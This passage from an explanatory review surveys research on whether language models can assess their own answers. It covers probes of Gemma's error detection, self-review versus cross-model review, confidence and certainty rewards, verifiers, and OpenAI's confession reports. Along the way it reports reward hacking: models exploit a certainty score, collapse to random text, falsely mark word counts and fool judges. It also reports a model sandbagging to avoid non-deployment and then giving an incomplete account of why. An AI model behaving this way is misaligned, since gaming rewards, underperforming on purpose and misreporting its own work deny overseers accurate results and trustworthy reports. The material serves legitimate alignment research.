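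Gemma's activations at the line break right after its answer, before the request to check it, best predicted whether Gemma would judge the answer correct. Among wrong answers, a probe on these activations predicted which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of measures of its visible behaviour, including its stated confidence. The probe also weakly predicted which revisions would succeed (AUROC 0.614), while visible behaviour did no better than chance.

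To test whether Gemma uses this signal, the researchers scrambled the model's representation of the answer, which cut d′ for detecting errors from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of the loss. They call the evaluation "second-order", meaning that it is partly separate from the process that produced the answer and can disagree with it. This is weaker than the second-order computation Singh and colleagues ask for, because the evaluation could be about the answer rather than Gemma's processing.

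Kumaran and colleagues compare this error detection to recognition rather than recall. A person who can't recall a capital city may still see that a suggested one is wrong, no matter who suggests it. Gemma could also judge answers it hadn't written. Its d′ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own. Its own mistakes are harder to detect because they are the answers that were most plausible to it. The signal is internal, but Gemma seems to compute it by rereading the answer.

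### Reviewing one's own work and other people's

A model has no private memory of writing an answer. The activations that produced the answer depend only on the weights and the text, so a second copy of the model given the same conversation would recompute them. Any private advantage a model has in finding and correcting its own mistakes should therefore show up when it is compared with a different model of similar ability.

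Most comparisons show the opposite. Lu and colleagues had 37 models check solutions to nine kinds of problem, and measured how much more accurate the approved solutions were than the full set. If a model solves 60% of problems and 80% of the solutions that a checker approves are right, the gain is 20 points. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most when the checker came from another model family. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the solutions they were checking were more similar to their own.

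Part of this gap may come from the choice of solutions. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, so checking them can gain little. The answers it checks from other families include those of much weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to see. Also, when the reviewer rewrites the answer instead of just approving it, a stronger reviewer may solve the problem itself. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) therefore sorts the results by which of the two models gets a problem right alone.

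The surrounding conversation also affects a model's judgement. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models were worse at telling working code from failing code just after writing it than when they saw it in a new conversation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, gave text higher scores when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Neither effect requires a model to have access to its internal states.

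Models don't always favor their own work, though. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four mid-range models corrections to drafts that had broken an instruction, such as one to avoid commas. A program had confirmed that every correction worked. The models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts, and models from other families rejected 20.4% of the same corrections. With only 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude and OpenAI's Codex each reviewed their own drafts, with opposite effects, perhaps because one of them checks more of its code while writing it.

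Tae-Eun Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison between strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them, either in the same conversation or in a new one, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them too. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Claude scored 27.1% in the same conversation and 28.6% in a new one. Neither this difference nor the one between Claude in a new conversation and GPT-5.4 was statistically significant.

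This evidence is weak. Song couldn't verify all the records of Claude's reviews, and left out one run of doubtful origin. The errors were also planted, so we can learn little from the results about mistakes that come from gaps in Claude's own knowledge, which a different model should be better at finding.

Still, none of these comparisons shows that a model finds mistakes better because they are its own. Rereading and a second attempt are enough to explain the gains so far, and any contribution from introspection is too small to detect. Gemma's trivia answers might be an exception, since *Masked by Consensus* found a small private signal for facts, though none for maths. Testing this would require giving Gemma's answers to another model that knows about as much trivia and checking whether that model finds fewer of the mistakes than Gemma does.

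A second model may be useful mainly because it catches errors the first one misses. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of Song's planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come as much from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer as from using a different model.

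## Using a model's self-assessment to train it

Reviewing an answer helps only if a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers can train it to do so by making self-assessment part of the reward. They mostly use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is normally 1 if an attempt's answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

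### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward of 1 or 0 encourages guessing, because a wrong guess costs no more than "I don't know". Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and subtracted the squared gap between q and the outcome:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model states 0.7, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states 1.0, the penalty is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.30. In general, if an answer has a chance p of being right, the average penalty for stating q is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

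A model could also avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, but the correctness term makes this a bad strategy. With an honest confidence p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the answer most likely to be right gets the highest reward. Some other penalties don't guarantee that honesty is the better strategy. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

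Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them. For comparison, they trained a second copy for correctness alone. They also trained a third copy as a classifier, which read the second copy's solutions and predicted which were right. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

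| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, judged by the classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The confidence reward greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. It also made the model's confidence useful for choosing between answers. When the researchers sampled several answers and weighted each one's vote by the model's stated confidence in it, the winning answer was right more often than with a simple majority vote.

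The classifier is an outside observer, and on the original task it did nearly as well as the model judging itself. When the researchers repeated the training on maths problems, the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. The self-judging model did better on new tasks, and Damani and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it uses the same internal representations to answer and to judge. But the model also wrote out its doubts before stating its confidence. When the researchers told it to skip this step, its calibration error on new tasks rose to 0.26, slightly higher than the classifier's, so an outside observer that wrote out its doubts might have done as well.

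Even after this training, the model was often overconfident on new tasks, where its confidence in several incompatible answers could add up to more than 1. Stated confidence can also get stuck during training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports runs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept stating a confidence of about 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved, even though it often expressed high confidence in the same answers in its written analysis.

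### Predicting one's own attempts

Better confidence doesn't by itself make a model better at solving problems. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, tested more directly whether learning about its own problem-solving does. Their model attempted each maths problem 16 times. In response to a separate prompt, it also made eight sets of predictions about those attempts, and each set earned the average of three scores:

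- **Difficulty.** The model predicts the share of attempts that will succeed. The score is 0.01 raised to the power of the error, so being off by 15 percentage points halves it.
- **Length.** The score is 1 if the predicted length falls between those of the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise.
- **Ideas.** The model lists mathematical ideas it expects to use. The score is the share of them that appear in more correct attempts than incorrect ones.

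The attempts themselves earned the usual reward for right answers. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Ordinary training | Training with self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.8% | 60.6% |

The predictions made up 15.5% of the text the model generated in training, but accuracy was also higher for the same training time. A faster version used the predictions to save computation after the first 80 steps. It skipped problems that the model predicted it would always or never solve, because the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same reward. It also cut off attempts that ran well past the predicted length. This version reached the accuracy of ordinary training 1.28 times faster.

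Kim and colleagues argue that better self-knowledge caused the gains. With ordinary training, the model kept predicting a success rate above 80%, far higher than its real one. With the new rewards, the predicted rate fell until about step 80 and then followed the real rate, just as accuracy began to climb quickly. Across versions saved during training, accuracy correlated more closely with prediction scores than with the number of training steps. But this is only a correlation, and a model that is getting better at maths may also get better at judging maths problems.

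The gains also depend on the settings and the model. With 0.005 instead of 0.01 in the difficulty score, Qwen3-4B averaged 43.7%, barely better than with ordinary training. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by about six points on one set of problems but by less than one point on each of the other three.

Some of the benefit may have come from learning about mathematics. The score for ideas depends on which attempts were right, so it gives the model information about which methods work. When Kim and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained Qwen3-8B ideas predicted by the other model as hints, its average rose from 51.2% to about 54.1%, close to the other model's 55.7%. They chose ideas with high scores, which may have made the hints unusually good. Still, a hint about which theorem to use contains no information about the model using it. A better test of self-knowledge would be to train a model to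 predict another model's success rates and solution lengths, and see whether its own accuracy improved as much.

### Certainty in place of an answer key

These methods still need an answer key, which is expensive to produce and doesn't exist for unsolved problems. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced it with the model's certainty. The training software calculates this certainty from the model's next-token probabilities, without asking the model to report it. It measures how far the probabilities are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averages the result over the whole solution. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5/0.5 would score 0, 0.9/0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99/0.01 would score 1.61. Training then favours solutions in which the model was more certain than in its other solutions to the same problem.

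Training a model with its own self-assessment worked surprisingly well at first. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on competition maths rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% when it trained with the answer key. On programming problems, which it hadn't trained on, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, but fell to 8.5% when it trained with the maths answer key.

Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. By about step 100, the model in training had learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to the end of its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model's current probabilities determined the reward. The researchers concluded that updating the model that measures certainty along with the one in training prevents such exploitation.

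Later work shows that it doesn't prevent collapse. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues applied the same method to Qwen3-1.7B. Between training steps 30 and 80, the model's certainty score rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), rewarding certainty shortened a model's solutions to programming problems from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Certainty rose throughout, and the solutions became more repetitive.

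Rewarding agreement can fail in the same way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each question 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first, accuracy rose about as quickly as it did when training with an answer key. On one large set of competition problems, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earned the highest possible reward because all 32 answers agreed.

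### Why confidence rises while accuracy falls

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the collapse mathematically. Suppose the most common answer to a question has probability p. If training ran until it had fully adjusted to the current reward, the new probability would be:

p′ = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

The factor k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If k is 2 and p starts at 0.40, successive rounds raise it to 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula doesn't account for whether the answer is right, so the model becomes more confident in whatever it already preferred. This helps when the preferred answer is usually right, because the model then gives it more consistently.

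He and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B on 25 maths problems, one at a time, and rewarding it for certainty. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it only became more certain.

They also compared five rewards based on certainty or agreement. All of them raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, but in different ways. A reward based on the product of the token probabilities produced very short answers, because every extra token makes the product smaller. Rewards for low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), raising the sampling temperature changes how fast a model collapses but doesn't prevent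 the collapse.

Training on only a few problems seems safer. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Accuracy on other tests rose even when they chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong, so the model can't have improved by learning those answers. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from such training to learning the right output format, which might explain the result.

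Lu and colleagues propose a stricter comparison. They rank the tokens of each solution by certainty and compare solutions at ten points along the ranking, so that a few very certain passages can't offset doubtful ones. A solution beats another if it is more certain at eight or more points, and earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the others. At the end of training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% on 12 sets of problems, compared with 43.5% for the best version trained by Zhao and colleagues' method. But the model had reached 46.6% earlier in training, so the method reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it. The method still rewards certainty, and a model can be certain throughout a wrong solution.

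### A separately trained verifier

Self-assessment is a safer reward when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues had small Qwen models combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge their own solutions. The models briefly learned to exploit their own judgement, but recovered and kept improving. Their judgement could be accurate because checking a solution required only simple arithmetic.

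Checking a mathematical proof is much harder. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could give a bad proof the right score but invent the flaws, so they also trained a model to check whether the flaws it listed were real. After they added this check to the verifier's reward, the checking model's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

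The researchers then trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as the reward. When this model judged its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily see flaws. The researchers therefore trained it to produce a proof, an analysis of its flaws and a score for itself. If both parts followed the required format, it earned:

reward = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|)

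Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the quality of the model's analysis. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model scores it as perfect, but 0.24 if the model correctly describes its flaws. A perfect proof earns 0.76 if the model wrongly scores it 0, and up to 1 if the model scores it correctly. The model is therefore rewarded for assessing a bad proof honestly, but much more for fixing it.

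After this training, the model could revise its proofs until it found no more flaws, and repeated revision improved them. When it wrote 32 proofs of one statement, the proof it scored highest was better than average, according to the verifier. With a large search that checked each candidate proof 64 times, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

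These results don't isolate the effect of rewarding self-assessment, because the model also benefited from the verifier's scores and the extra computation. They also don't suggest that the model has private knowledge of its proofs. Shao and colleagues started its training from the verifier's weights and trained it to apply the same marking scheme that the verifier applies to any proof, so it checks its own work by reading it, as it would anyone else's.

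The verifier differs from a certainty score because its standard originally came from mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, though, Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs automatically, by having the models analyse each proof many times and check the flaws they reported. Samples of these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if the models consistently missed a flaw, they would label bad proofs as good, and training would reward such proofs.

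### Confessions

A model may learn to hide a shortcut if hiding it earns a better reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, the researchers asked it for a separate report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and any uncertainties. Another model scored the report only for honesty and completeness, and this score had no effect on the reward for the answer. The model could therefore be rewarded for admitting a shortcut without losing any reward the shortcut had earned.

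In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count the words reliably, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, not just those with misbehaviour. If so, the model failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it misbehaved in half the cases, or 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed cases involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Confessions are therefore least useful for errors the model doesn't know about.

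The judge model that scores the confessions can also be fooled, so a dishonest confession might still earn a high reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn it. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, but the judge would accept an honest admission 80% of the time, admitting the fault earns more reward on average. A model that cheated on purpose can point to exactly what it did, which makes its admission easy to check.

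One experiment tested this argument on tasks with word limits, using a judge that was bad at counting to score both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but it also came to confess to nearly all of its failures. The argument might not hold for misbehaviour that leaves little evidence in the text, because a denial could then be more convincing than an admission.

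In later tests of a newer version, training generally made the model more likely to say that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. But its self-reports got worse on a test for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the researchers told the model they wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases counted as misses, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid crossing that threshold.

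Confessions also had mixed results in revealing what had influenced an answer. Some tests measured whether a second model could detect the effect of a hint or a bias. Confessions sometimes helped, but in many of these tests the second model did worse with a confession than with the first model's written reasoning. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, a model may be better at describing what it did than at identifying why.

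Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can use its activations from the original answer as well as the text, which might give it more introspective access than an outside monitor has. A confession about the word limits doesn't require that access, since anyone can count the words. As of January 2026, the researchers hadn't tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own answers than about another model's.
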